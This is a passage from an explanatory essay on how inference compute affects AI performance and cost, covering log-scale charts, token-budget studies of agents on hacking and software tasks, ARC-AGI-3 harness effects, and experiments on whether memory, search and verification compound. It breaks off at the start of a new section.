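While AlphaEvolve works on a problem, its models improve only through what their prompts contain. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., January 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which also trains the model's weights on the one problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 steps, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, many of which start from good earlier solutions. A program scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning updates the model before the next step.

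Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[exp(β × r)],

where r is an attempt's score and β controls how strongly training favours the highest scores. Suppose four attempts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. With β = 10, the best one gets 95% of the total weight. The rule for choosing which earlier solution to build on resembles AlphaZero's, but it rates a solution by the best result that has come from it, not the average.

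TTT-Discover reached a bound of 0.380876 on a problem of Paul Erdős about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, where a smaller bound is better. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924, and the best human result was 0.380927. TTT-Discover also wrote programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Sampling from the same model without training gave worse results with the same total of 25,600 attempts. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

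The weights are trained only for the problem at hand, and the lasting product is the solution. The method also needs a score that distinguishes slightly better solutions from slightly worse ones, because a checker that can only accept or reject provides no signal for improvement until an attempt succeeds.

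## How much inference compute buys, and at what price

Whether to spend more on a problem than TTT-Discover did depends on how fast results improve as the budget grows. Developers usually plot this on a logarithmic axis, which is easy to misread.

### How to read a logarithmic compute axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, such as $10, $20 and $30. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, such as $10, $100 and $1,000. Charts of inference compute typically put the score on an ordinary vertical axis and the compute or cost on a logarithmic horizontal one. A straight line on such a chart means that

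score = a + b × log₁₀(cost),

so every tenfold increase in cost adds b points. Here are two models with invented numbers:

| Cost per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 15% |
| $10 | 40% | 40% |
| $100 | 60% | 65% |
| $1,000 | 80% | 90% |

Both models' scores rise in a straight line. But model A's first 20 extra points cost $9, the next 20 cost $90, and the next 20 cost $900. Doubling the budget adds six points, whether from $1 to $2 or from $500 to $1,000. The line must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%.

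The philosopher Toby Ord explains these charts, and what progress looks like on them, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). If model A became three times cheaper to run, its line would shift left, and it would gain almost 10 points at every budget. Ord considers this less impressive than a steeper line, like model B's, or a higher plateau, where a model can solve tasks the older one could not solve at any price. His example of a steeper line is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect the outcome. It halves the exponent in the compute needed to look ahead, which doubles the slope.

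### Ord's case that the gains were expensive

When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published charts of accuracy on the AIME exam against training compute and inference compute. Both showed accuracy rising steadily along a logarithmic compute axis with no numbers on it. Ord pointed out that compute had to grow exponentially to sustain that rise, as it also does when the same simple approach is tried repeatedly. Brown and colleagues' coverage curves for repeated attempts look just as straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the charts were little evidence of that.

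The next model, o3, scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, while o1 had reached 32%. OpenAI had never tested the two models at the same cost, so the gap doesn't measure progress over the few months between the results, although many people read it that way. At its highest setting, o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as o1 at its lowest and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

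In October 2025 Ord tried to work out how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from training and how much from longer traces. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at different lengths, with an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its base model. Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it. That distance is the gain from training when both models write the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes from longer traces.

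| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer traces | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest traces had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's answers. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, longer traces add to the cost of every answer.

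Ord then compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Earlier increases had added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of it. Once a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that the period of large gains from small additions of this kind of training was nearly over, and that more future progress would have to come from using more compute on each answer.

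### Larger tasks need more compute

Costs per task may also rise because the tasks are getting longer, as Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model that does a day's work will use more tokens than one that does five minutes' work, just as a person would need more time. Greenblatt therefore looks at the ratio between the cost of the model and the cost of a person doing the same task. If that ratio stays the same as tasks get longer, progress can continue without AI becoming more expensive than human labour, but if it rises with each gain, hiring a person eventually becomes cheaper.

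Greenblatt expects each model to have a range of task lengths over which its cost grows about as fast as a person's would. Beyond that range, each gain takes more and more compute. Better models extend the range, and Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from this, with a few exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the mathematical olympiad. The curves that illustrate the argument use invented data, so the argument still needs testing.

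A straight line on a logarithmic chart isn't necessarily a sign of waste. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take a skilled worker 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. A worker who never wastes a minute will finish 25% of them with a limit of one minute per task, 50% with ten minutes, 75% with 100 and all of them with 1,000. These results form a straight line on a logarithmic axis only because the tasks differ so much in length.

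The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured how the compute an agent needs depends on the length of the task. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July 2026, uses the successful run with the fewest tokens, by any agent, on each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks. The tokens needed grew as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. Doubling the human time therefore multiplied the tokens by about 1.6 to 2, as Greenblatt's argument requires. But AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These imply a much steeper rise, so the exponent is still uncertain.

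Ord replied to Greenblatt with published curves of agents' performance against cost. On some curves, the length of task an agent could complete grew faster than the cost at first, then much more slowly. The curves of successive OpenAI models also crossed, so the newer model was not cheaper at every length. Greenblatt objected that these curves came from cutting long runs off early. An agent that knew it had a small budget might plan differently and do better.

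### Separating training from inference

Ord's division of the gains between training and inference has two weaknesses. Anthropic had not said which model Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from, so Ord may have used the wrong base model. If the real one was better, training contributed even less than the table suggests, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. The more serious weakness is that training and longer traces work together. The older model couldn't have gained 28 points on MATH just by writing 30 times as much, because reinforcement learning made the extra length useful. Crediting those points to inference makes sense when working out who pays for them, but it understates what training did.

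Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, whose data Ord reanalysed, attributed about half of the benefit to each source. It also called its estimates highly uncertain and found that the gain varied widely between benchmarks. Later releases are even harder to analyse from outside, because a new model usually differs from the last in its data, design and both phases of training. Ord acknowledges that only the developers could run a clean comparison.

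Other evidence suggests that training compute still matters a great deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. This multiple varied and was largest for the smaller model on long, hard tasks, which fits the comparison with a 14-times-larger model described earlier.

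An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares this horizon across models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods hardly changed. The horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, though the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models and most of the horizons were estimated from other test scores.

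They used the relationship to forecast the effect of slower growth in compute. If OpenAI's spending on compute grew as slowly after 2028 as the company projected at the time, agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms. It would fail if AI systems sped up that research by doing it themselves.

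Better models have not always required larger training runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used at most 10²⁶ operations in all their training, including reinforcement learning. The strongest models could have used more, and we can't tell from the statement how much of the improvement came from longer inference and how much from better data or methods.

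### Agents with larger token budgets

Testers have to limit how long an agent runs, but until recently the limit rarely mattered. Older agents lost track of what they had done or got stuck after an early mistake, so letting them continue mostly wasted money. AISI and the security company Irregular found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) that models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed.

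AISI gave each agent up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A context window holds far fewer, so a tool shortened the record of earlier work as the agent went on. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling.

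The runs were not very expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of Irregular's harder exercises cost up to $20 per run, and a few approached $100.

Irregular also calculates the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose runs costing $2 succeed 5% of the time, runs costing $10 succeed 40% of the time, and runs costing $25 succeed 45% of the time. The cost per success is then $40, $25 and about $56. These numbers are invented, but the measured curves also fell and then rose. The cost per success is high at first because agents have to stop before they can finish. It rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake.

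The July study extended the tests to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved performance on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. According to AISI, extra compute helps when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an attack, and does little when feedback is weak or missing. Dependence on verification limited repeated attempts in the same way.

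For the hacking exercises, AISI also estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. The budget grew 20-fold and the task length sevenfold, so the allowance per hour of human work nearly tripled, from 1.25 million tokens to 3.6 million. These budgets are limits, and many runs stop before reaching them. Still, Ord and Greenblatt each seem to be partly right, since most of the larger budget goes to longer tasks, but the price per hour of work also rises. That price is still low in absolute terms, as 14 hours of a security expert's time would cost far more than the most expensive AISI run in March.

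### Scaling beyond the training budget

During reinforcement learning, a model adapts to a certain amount of compute per task. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks what happens when a user gives it more. If no trace in training was longer than 100,000 tokens, performance might stop improving beyond that length, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

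A single enormous task in training should not affect this measure, because a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore sets the boundary N at the 99th percentile of training compute, so that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of the total. In a run with two million tasks of 10¹⁷ operations each and one task of 10²¹, the large task uses about half a percent of the compute, so N stays at 10¹⁷.

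Two numbers then describe how well a method extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If N is 100,000 tokens and a model improves until it has used 2 million, the ceiling is 20. The slope compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier trend would predict:

slope = (actual score at x − score at N) ÷ (predicted score at x − score at N),

where x is a budget above N. Suppose a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 20 points with each tenfold increase. The trend predicts 70% at 10 × N. If the model actually scores 60%, its slope at that point is 0.5. A slope of 1 means that the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 that extra compute has stopped helping.

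Tillman places o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models that could not go beyond their training budgets, and thinks developers began to overcome this limit only within the past year. Some independent results fit that history. In the s1 experiment, forcing a model to continue its reasoning stopped helping after about six extensions. AISI's older agents levelled off early, and it observed a change starting in November 2025. MIRI found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time.

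None of these measurements determines N, which developers don't disclose. AISI's figure of 10 to 50 times is relative to the budgets that testers normally allow, not to N. The newer models may have trained on much longer tasks, in which case N has grown and the models haven't extrapolated. The tool that shortened the agents' history may also explain some of the gain. AISI could not measure how much, though old and new models used the same type of tool and only the new ones gained so much. The slope is also an imperfect measure of progress because scores near 100% have little room to rise, so it will fall on an easy benchmark even if the model is still getting better at hard problems.

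Tillman believes that many methods either have no absolute ceiling or have one at thousands or even a million times N. In MIRI's data, however, performance eventually levelled off for models from every period studied. Differences between tasks could explain the disagreement. Tillman expects high ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise small steps forward, and lower ones where it cannot.

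If extrapolation becomes common, a developer could pay for a few very long runs to find out what a model can do at a budget it never used in training. Safety testing would be harder, because a model could pass a test at an affordable budget and still have dangerous abilities at a larger one.

### What one score at one budget hides

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has called for reporting benchmark scores as a curve against inference compute instead of as a single number. The invented models in the first table show why. Model A ranks first at $1 per task, the two models tie at $10, and model B ranks first at $100. Each result is correct, but a user who saw only one of them couldn't predict the others.

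METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes two ways to compare models when spending affects their scores (METR 2026). A tester can fix the budget and compare scores, which works well if scores level off early but misleads if they are still rising when the money runs out. Or the tester can fix a target score and compare what each model costs to reach it, which leaves out any model that can't reach the target. METR also proposes comparing agents with people who have the same budget. It defines the expenditure horizon as the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the person. METR thinks that on most tasks, agents currently do better with small budgets and people make better use of large ones.

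Even a curve of success rates can understate a gain in reliability, because going from 95% to 100% may be worth far more to a business than going from 40% to 45%. METR therefore suggests plotting −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This equals 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%, so each increase of 1 means a tenth as many failures.

Estimates of how fast AI is improving also depend on the token budget. Over the past year, the length of hacking exercise that the best models could complete doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per task, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The lower limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and new models have improved most on those tasks. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert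 about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A larger budget doesn't make an older model perform like a newer one, though. *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger budgets, shortened histories and repeated submissions. METR quotes it as finding that newer models were ahead mainly because they could solve more tasks and solved them more reliably, and less because they used fewer tokens. But AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

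### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, introduced in March 2026, shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and goal by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a person.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. Both setups call the model repeatedly during a game. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses the history when it gets long. Without them, the model loses the reasoning behind its earlier moves and has to reconstruct it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported that these features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score while it wrote fewer tokens.

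TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) gives a cost of $4 per task for GPT-6.2 Astra, but on a different set of tests from ARC-AGI-3. The detailed ARC-AGI-3 costs are for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The first row of the table comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers a test on 55 games. The last column assumes that GPT-6 Astra also played 55 games.

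| Model and setup | Score | Total cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | over $10,000 | over $180 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup, maximum effort | 62.7% | $26,098 | about $475 |
| GPT-6 Astra, adapter, high effort | 99.9% | $18,817 | about $340 |

The adapter raised the score by 37 points and lowered the cost by 28%. With the reasoning setting at "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its result with maximum reasoning in the standard setup. When both setups solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times as fast. On this test, remembering earlier work helped much more than additional reasoning. A chart of score against compute would show this only if it had a separate line for each setup.

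The most widely shared comparison was between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web points out that the two scores came from different setups, so the gap reflects both a better model and better software. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. At about nine games per session, a completed game cost roughly $18, so GPT-6 Astra's best run was about 19 times as expensive as a person. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 had cost about 1,000 times as much as a person. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed.

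### How fast prices fall

A high price for a new result is usually temporary. In the January 2025 essay, Ord used Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, while compute gets 1.4 times cheaper. Together these lower the price about fourfold each year, so a result that costs $3,000 would cost $3 in about five years. Ord described o3's score as a preview of what would be affordable around 2030, and guessed that in less than six years AI would beat that score for what it costs to pay a human.

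Such a decline would shift the invented model A's curve on a logarithmic chart without changing its shape. An 80% score that costs $1,000 now would cost $250 after a year and about $16 after three. Someone who always spends $10 per task would gain 12 points a year.

Actual rates vary a lot. A 2025 Epoch AI study cited by METR found that prices have fallen "rapidly but unequally across tasks". Ord's fourfold estimate was based on progress in training, and Ord warned that inference might improve faster or slower. Low-cost performance on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles has improved rapidly. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and that all the winning programs are open source and can run offline.

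Price per token is a poor guide to how the cost of a task changes, because a newer model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens, or cost less per token but write longer traces. The time per task can also fall. OpenAI reports that in simulations of office work on a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

Cheaper results don't necessarily lead to smaller bills. Gundlach and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that METR quotes, found that any fixed level of ability soon becomes much cheaper, but that reaching the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. As the price of a one-hour task falls, users start giving agents tasks that take a day. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on a MirrorCode task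 that would have taken a human engineer weeks. A billion tokens would cost $50,000 at GPT-6 Astra's output price, but most tokens in a long agent run are text that the model rereads, which costs less.

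## Do search, verification and memory compound?

Falling prices let a developer buy more search for the same money. The argument that the gains compound goes further. Set out in steps, it is:

1. Today's models lack abilities that general intelligence needs, chiefly sustained reasoning, planning and long-term memory.
2. With more compute at inference, a model can find answers that it doesn't give at first.
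3. A verifier can separate enough of the right answers from the wrong ones.
4. The system can keep the verified answers, either in a memory or by training on them.
5. What it keeps helps with problems that it has not yet solved.
6. Each round brings at least as much improvement as the last, or brings it at a lower cost.

The evidence so far supports the steps about search, verification and storage in at least some fields. But those steps could all be true of a system that improves once and then levels off. The dispute is mainly about whether stored results help with new problems, and whether the gains continue from round to round.

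### Who holds which premises

In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis named the abilities still missing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes them as "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory". Hierarchical planning means dividing a plan into smaller plans, which are then divided again. Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away. The interview is evidence for the first premise only, since a list of missing abilities doesn't imply that supplying them would start a loop.

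*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new information for the long term, a gap they call "perhaps the most significant bottleneck". They say a mind, like an engine, is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components".

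In their total, a high score on one ability makes up for a low score on another, which isn't how an engine works. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory still gets nine points towards AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore uses averages that penalise weak areas. If nine abilities score 90% and one scores zero, the ordinary average is 81%, but the geometric mean is zero because it multiplies the scores. On that view, adding memory to an otherwise capable system should help a great deal.

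In a January 2025 comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the main use of a model like o1 is "not to deploy it, but to generate training ...". When o1 reaches a right answer after a long search, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train a better successor on the clean version. Niu and colleagues call this training-time amortization and distinguish it from improvement during use, because the benefit arrives only with a later training run.

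Gwern presented this as a guess at OpenAI's thinking and cautioned that unless the training carries over to very different tasks, it might raise benchmark scores once, after which progress would return to normal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more confident. The same comment quotes him in November 2024 describing a path on which "the work we are doing just keeps compounding".

### A toy model of compounding

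Suppose the first round of search, checking and storage brings a gain of 1, and each later round brings r times the gain of the one before. After n rounds the total is

1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1) = (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r),

or simply n if r is exactly 1.

| Rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 20 | 57.3 |
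| No end | 2 | 10 | No limit | No limit |

With r = 0.5, the total gain approaches 2, and most of it comes in the first few rounds. With r = 0.9, the total approaches 10. At r = 1, each round adds the same amount, and gains compound in the strong sense only when r is above 1. With r = 1.1, the total is about 16 after ten rounds and grows faster with each round.

After three rounds, though, r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 give totals of 2.7 and 3.3, a difference that ordinary benchmark noise could hide. A short experiment can therefore show that a loop works without showing whether it will level off. The value of r could also start above 1 and fall as the easy improvements run out.

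To estimate r, a researcher would run many rounds with the same compute in each, freeze the system after every round, and test it on new problems. The ratio of each gain in test score to the previous gain estimates r. A second system should get the same compute but discard its results after each round, so that comparing the two shows how much keeping the results contributes. People should not repair either system during the experiment.

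The value of r also depends on the scale. If accuracy goes from 60% to 80% to 90%, the gains are 20 points and then 10, which gives r = 0.5. But the error rate halved both times, so r = 1 on a scale that counts halvings. An open-ended scale, such as an Elo rating or the length of the tasks an agent can complete, avoids the ceiling at 100%.

Earlier results give only a rough idea of r. The generation-verification gap that Song and colleagues measured in self-training nearly vanished within two or three rounds, which suggests an r well below 1. The Nemotron olympiad system gained 69 points in its second round of refinement, 7 in the next two together, and none in the last four, but it was working on a fixed set of problems, and the later rounds were left with the hardest ones. AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks, but in Go it had a perfect verifier and an endless supply of new games.

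### Testing whether two ingredients help each other

A cheaper experiment asks whether two ingredients strengthen each other at all. It needs four versions of a system: one with neither ingredient, one with each alone, and one with both. Then

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither.

Suppose a system scores 40% without memory or extra search, 50% with memory alone and 45% with extra search alone. If the gains simply add, it will score 55% with both. A score of 60% would mean an interaction of +5 points, so memory and search help each other. A score of 50% would mean an interaction of −5 points, so their gains partly overlap. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to three factors, subtracting the baseline and the separate effects from the actual result.

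A positive interaction doesn't prove that r is above 1, because memory might make search twice as productive once and never improve it again. The version with both ingredients also tends to use more compute, so a fair comparison has to give the others an equal budget. *Memory as Belief* (2026) did this for several memory methods, giving each three attempts per question and the same judge to choose among them. One random attempt with its own method matched or came close to the best of three from the strongest competitor, so in that test a better memory helped about as much as two more attempts and a judge.

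### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment that combines memory with repeated attempts. Its agent works through tasks on simulated websites one after another. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct result, and writes lessons from both successes and failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. On the next task, the agent gets the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks.

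With extra search, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the model compares the attempts before it writes the lessons. The comparison helps show which details mattered. If the agent checked the order number in every attempt that worked and in none that failed, the check probably helped.

These are the success rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of web navigation:

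| | One attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.0% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 49.7% | 55.1% |

Five attempts add 3.2 points without memory and 5.4 points with it, an interaction of +2.2 points. That is about four tasks out of fewer than 190, so it could easily be luck. Another version of the system, which drew lessons from each of the five attempts without comparing them, reached 52.4%, which makes the interaction −0.5 points. If the extra benefit is real, it comes from comparing the attempts.

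Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether more attempts improve the memory itself. They scored one attempt picked at random from the five, which removes the advantage of choosing the best. Success on the shopping tasks still rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. Across all WebArena tasks, it rose by 2.4 to 3.0 points, depending on which of three models was used. With two older memory designs, success on the shopping tasks rose by only 0.6 and 1.1 points.

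This is better evidence for compounding than the table, because extra search on earlier tasks seems to have produced lessons that helped with later ones. Ouyang and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle", but the agent went through the tasks only once, and the published totals don't show whether the benefit grew, held steady or shrank as the memory filled up.

### Later experiments

Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2026), in *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification*, report the largest interaction. They gave GPT-5.6-sol 24 hours to improve a workflow, the program that directs how a second model writes and repairs proofs. In the ordinary version of this process, GPT-5.6-sol looks at failures and edits the workflow. In the full version, it also proposes explanations when failures recur, runs small programs to test them, and keeps a record of its investigation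 between rounds.

The starting workflow solved 29.4% of held-out Lean problems. The ordinary version raised this to 49.4% and the full version to 71.2%. On programs that need a proof of correctness in Verus, a software verification tool, the figures were 14.8%, 33.4% and 59.2%. When the team removed either the tests or the memory, the full version kept more than half of its advantage on Lean. On Verus it lost nearly all of its advantage in both cases, so a memory of untested explanations gave almost no benefit there.

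This experiment comes close to the loop in the argument because it combines memory with checking and uses both to improve the system. However, the Verus test had only 46 problems. The ordinary version also lacks more than memory and checking: it has no part that detects recurring failures, so it isn't an exact "neither" condition.

In two other studies, the ingredients added up or overlapped. *VeriLogic* (2026) combined training on checked reasoning with revision guided by Lean's feedback, using a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on logic problems. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, had an agent translate 400 theorems into Lean, with or without the compiler's feedback and a tool for looking up definitions in the library. The table sets these results beside the others:

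| Task | A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | Memory, five attempts | 39.0 | 49.7 | 42.2 | 55.1 | +2.2 |
| Verus programs | Memory, executed tests | 33.4 | 33.0 | 36.7 | 59.2 | +22.9 |
| Lean proofs | Memory, executed tests | 49.4 | 63.4 | 60.9 | 71.2 | −3.7 |
| Logic problems | Training, Lean feedback | 90.0 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 96.5 | +0.2 |
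| Lean statements | Library lookup, compiler feedback | 19.8 | 33.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 | −12.5 |

Library lookup added 13 points when the agent had no compiler feedback, but less than one point when it did. The model can use either one to find out that a name it used doesn't exist, so an agent that has one gains little from the other.

With logic scores so close to the ceiling, whether the gains from training and feedback compound depends on the scale. In percentage points, the two gains add almost exactly. Measured by errors, training alone removed 37% and feedback alone removed 26%. If these effects were independent, the two together would remove 53% of errors, but they removed 65%.

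How a system searches may also affect the value of memory. Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, tested agents that write notes about each attempt at a problem before making the next. On 69 questions about a database of facts, the notes raised accuracy from 23.2% to 34.8% with Monte Carlo tree search. With five separate attempts, where a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, the notes raised accuracy only from 31.9% to 33.3%. But on 51 database queries, the gains under the two kinds of search were similar, at 11.8 and 9.8 points, and the samples are too small to settle the question.

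Adding more parts can also make an agent worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. In every setting, some smaller combination did at least as well as all five together. On HotpotQA, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. A formula that added a fixed effect for each part accounted for 92% of the variation between combinations, which leaves little room for compounding. Using all five parts hurt a larger Llama model less and did not hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, but the extra parts barely helped Haiku. In most of these agents the parts were just extra instructions in the prompt, and nothing carried over from one question to the next.

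Smaller studies suggest that memory helps most when the agent uses it together with a check. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested an agent on 36 tasks that required it to find a set number of items. Its success rate was 44.4% when it remembered which pages it had searched, and 72.2% when it also kept track of candidates in the form the verifier would count. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) likewise found that memory alone gave a modest gain and was most useful alongside a component that controlled the agent's actions.

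### Tasks without a reliable verifier

Most work has no proof checker, and a verifier that accepts wrong answers limits the precision that search can reach. In *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a June interview on the No Priors podcast, OpenAI's Noam Brown described a range of tasks, from those where extra thinking doesn't help to those where it eventually gives the answer. A person who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born won't find out by thinking for a week, but anyone can eventually solve a Sudoku by trying numbers, because they can check the grid against the rules.

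One reply is that models can build the missing verifiers. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes a verifier for each agent task. On a set of dialogue tasks, its verdicts scored 0.787 for agreement, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.563 for a general coding agent. Without the component that supplies the task's unstated rules, its score fell to 0.472. Someone still has to know those rules, so this reply works best in fields where they are written down.

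Another reply is that a loop may tolerate a mediocre verifier. ReasoningBank's judge was right about only 72.7% of attempts. When Ouyang and colleagues varied a simulated judge's accuracy from 70% to 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed, though perfect labels worked best. A lesson from a misjudged attempt can still contain useful advice about a website. Training a model on misjudged answers may not be as harmless, though.

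### Errors that stay in the system

Stored errors can also lead to more errors, as Wang and colleagues found when agents kept the rules they had written. A loop that stores more each round gives such errors more chances to spread, which could lower r even as the memory grows.

Developers can respond by checking the memory as well as the answers. *MemGuard* (2026) stores the verifier's verdict with each entry and continues to test entries after storing them. Removing the maintenance that handles duplicate, outdated and conflicting entries lowered success the most, and removing the check before storage lowered it second most. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to manage its own memory. Adding a verifier's feedback on the memory operations raised the model's scores on three benchmarks by 6 to 10 points. Both methods depend on a verifier that recognises the error, so they help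 least where checking is weak.

### When the model catches up with its search

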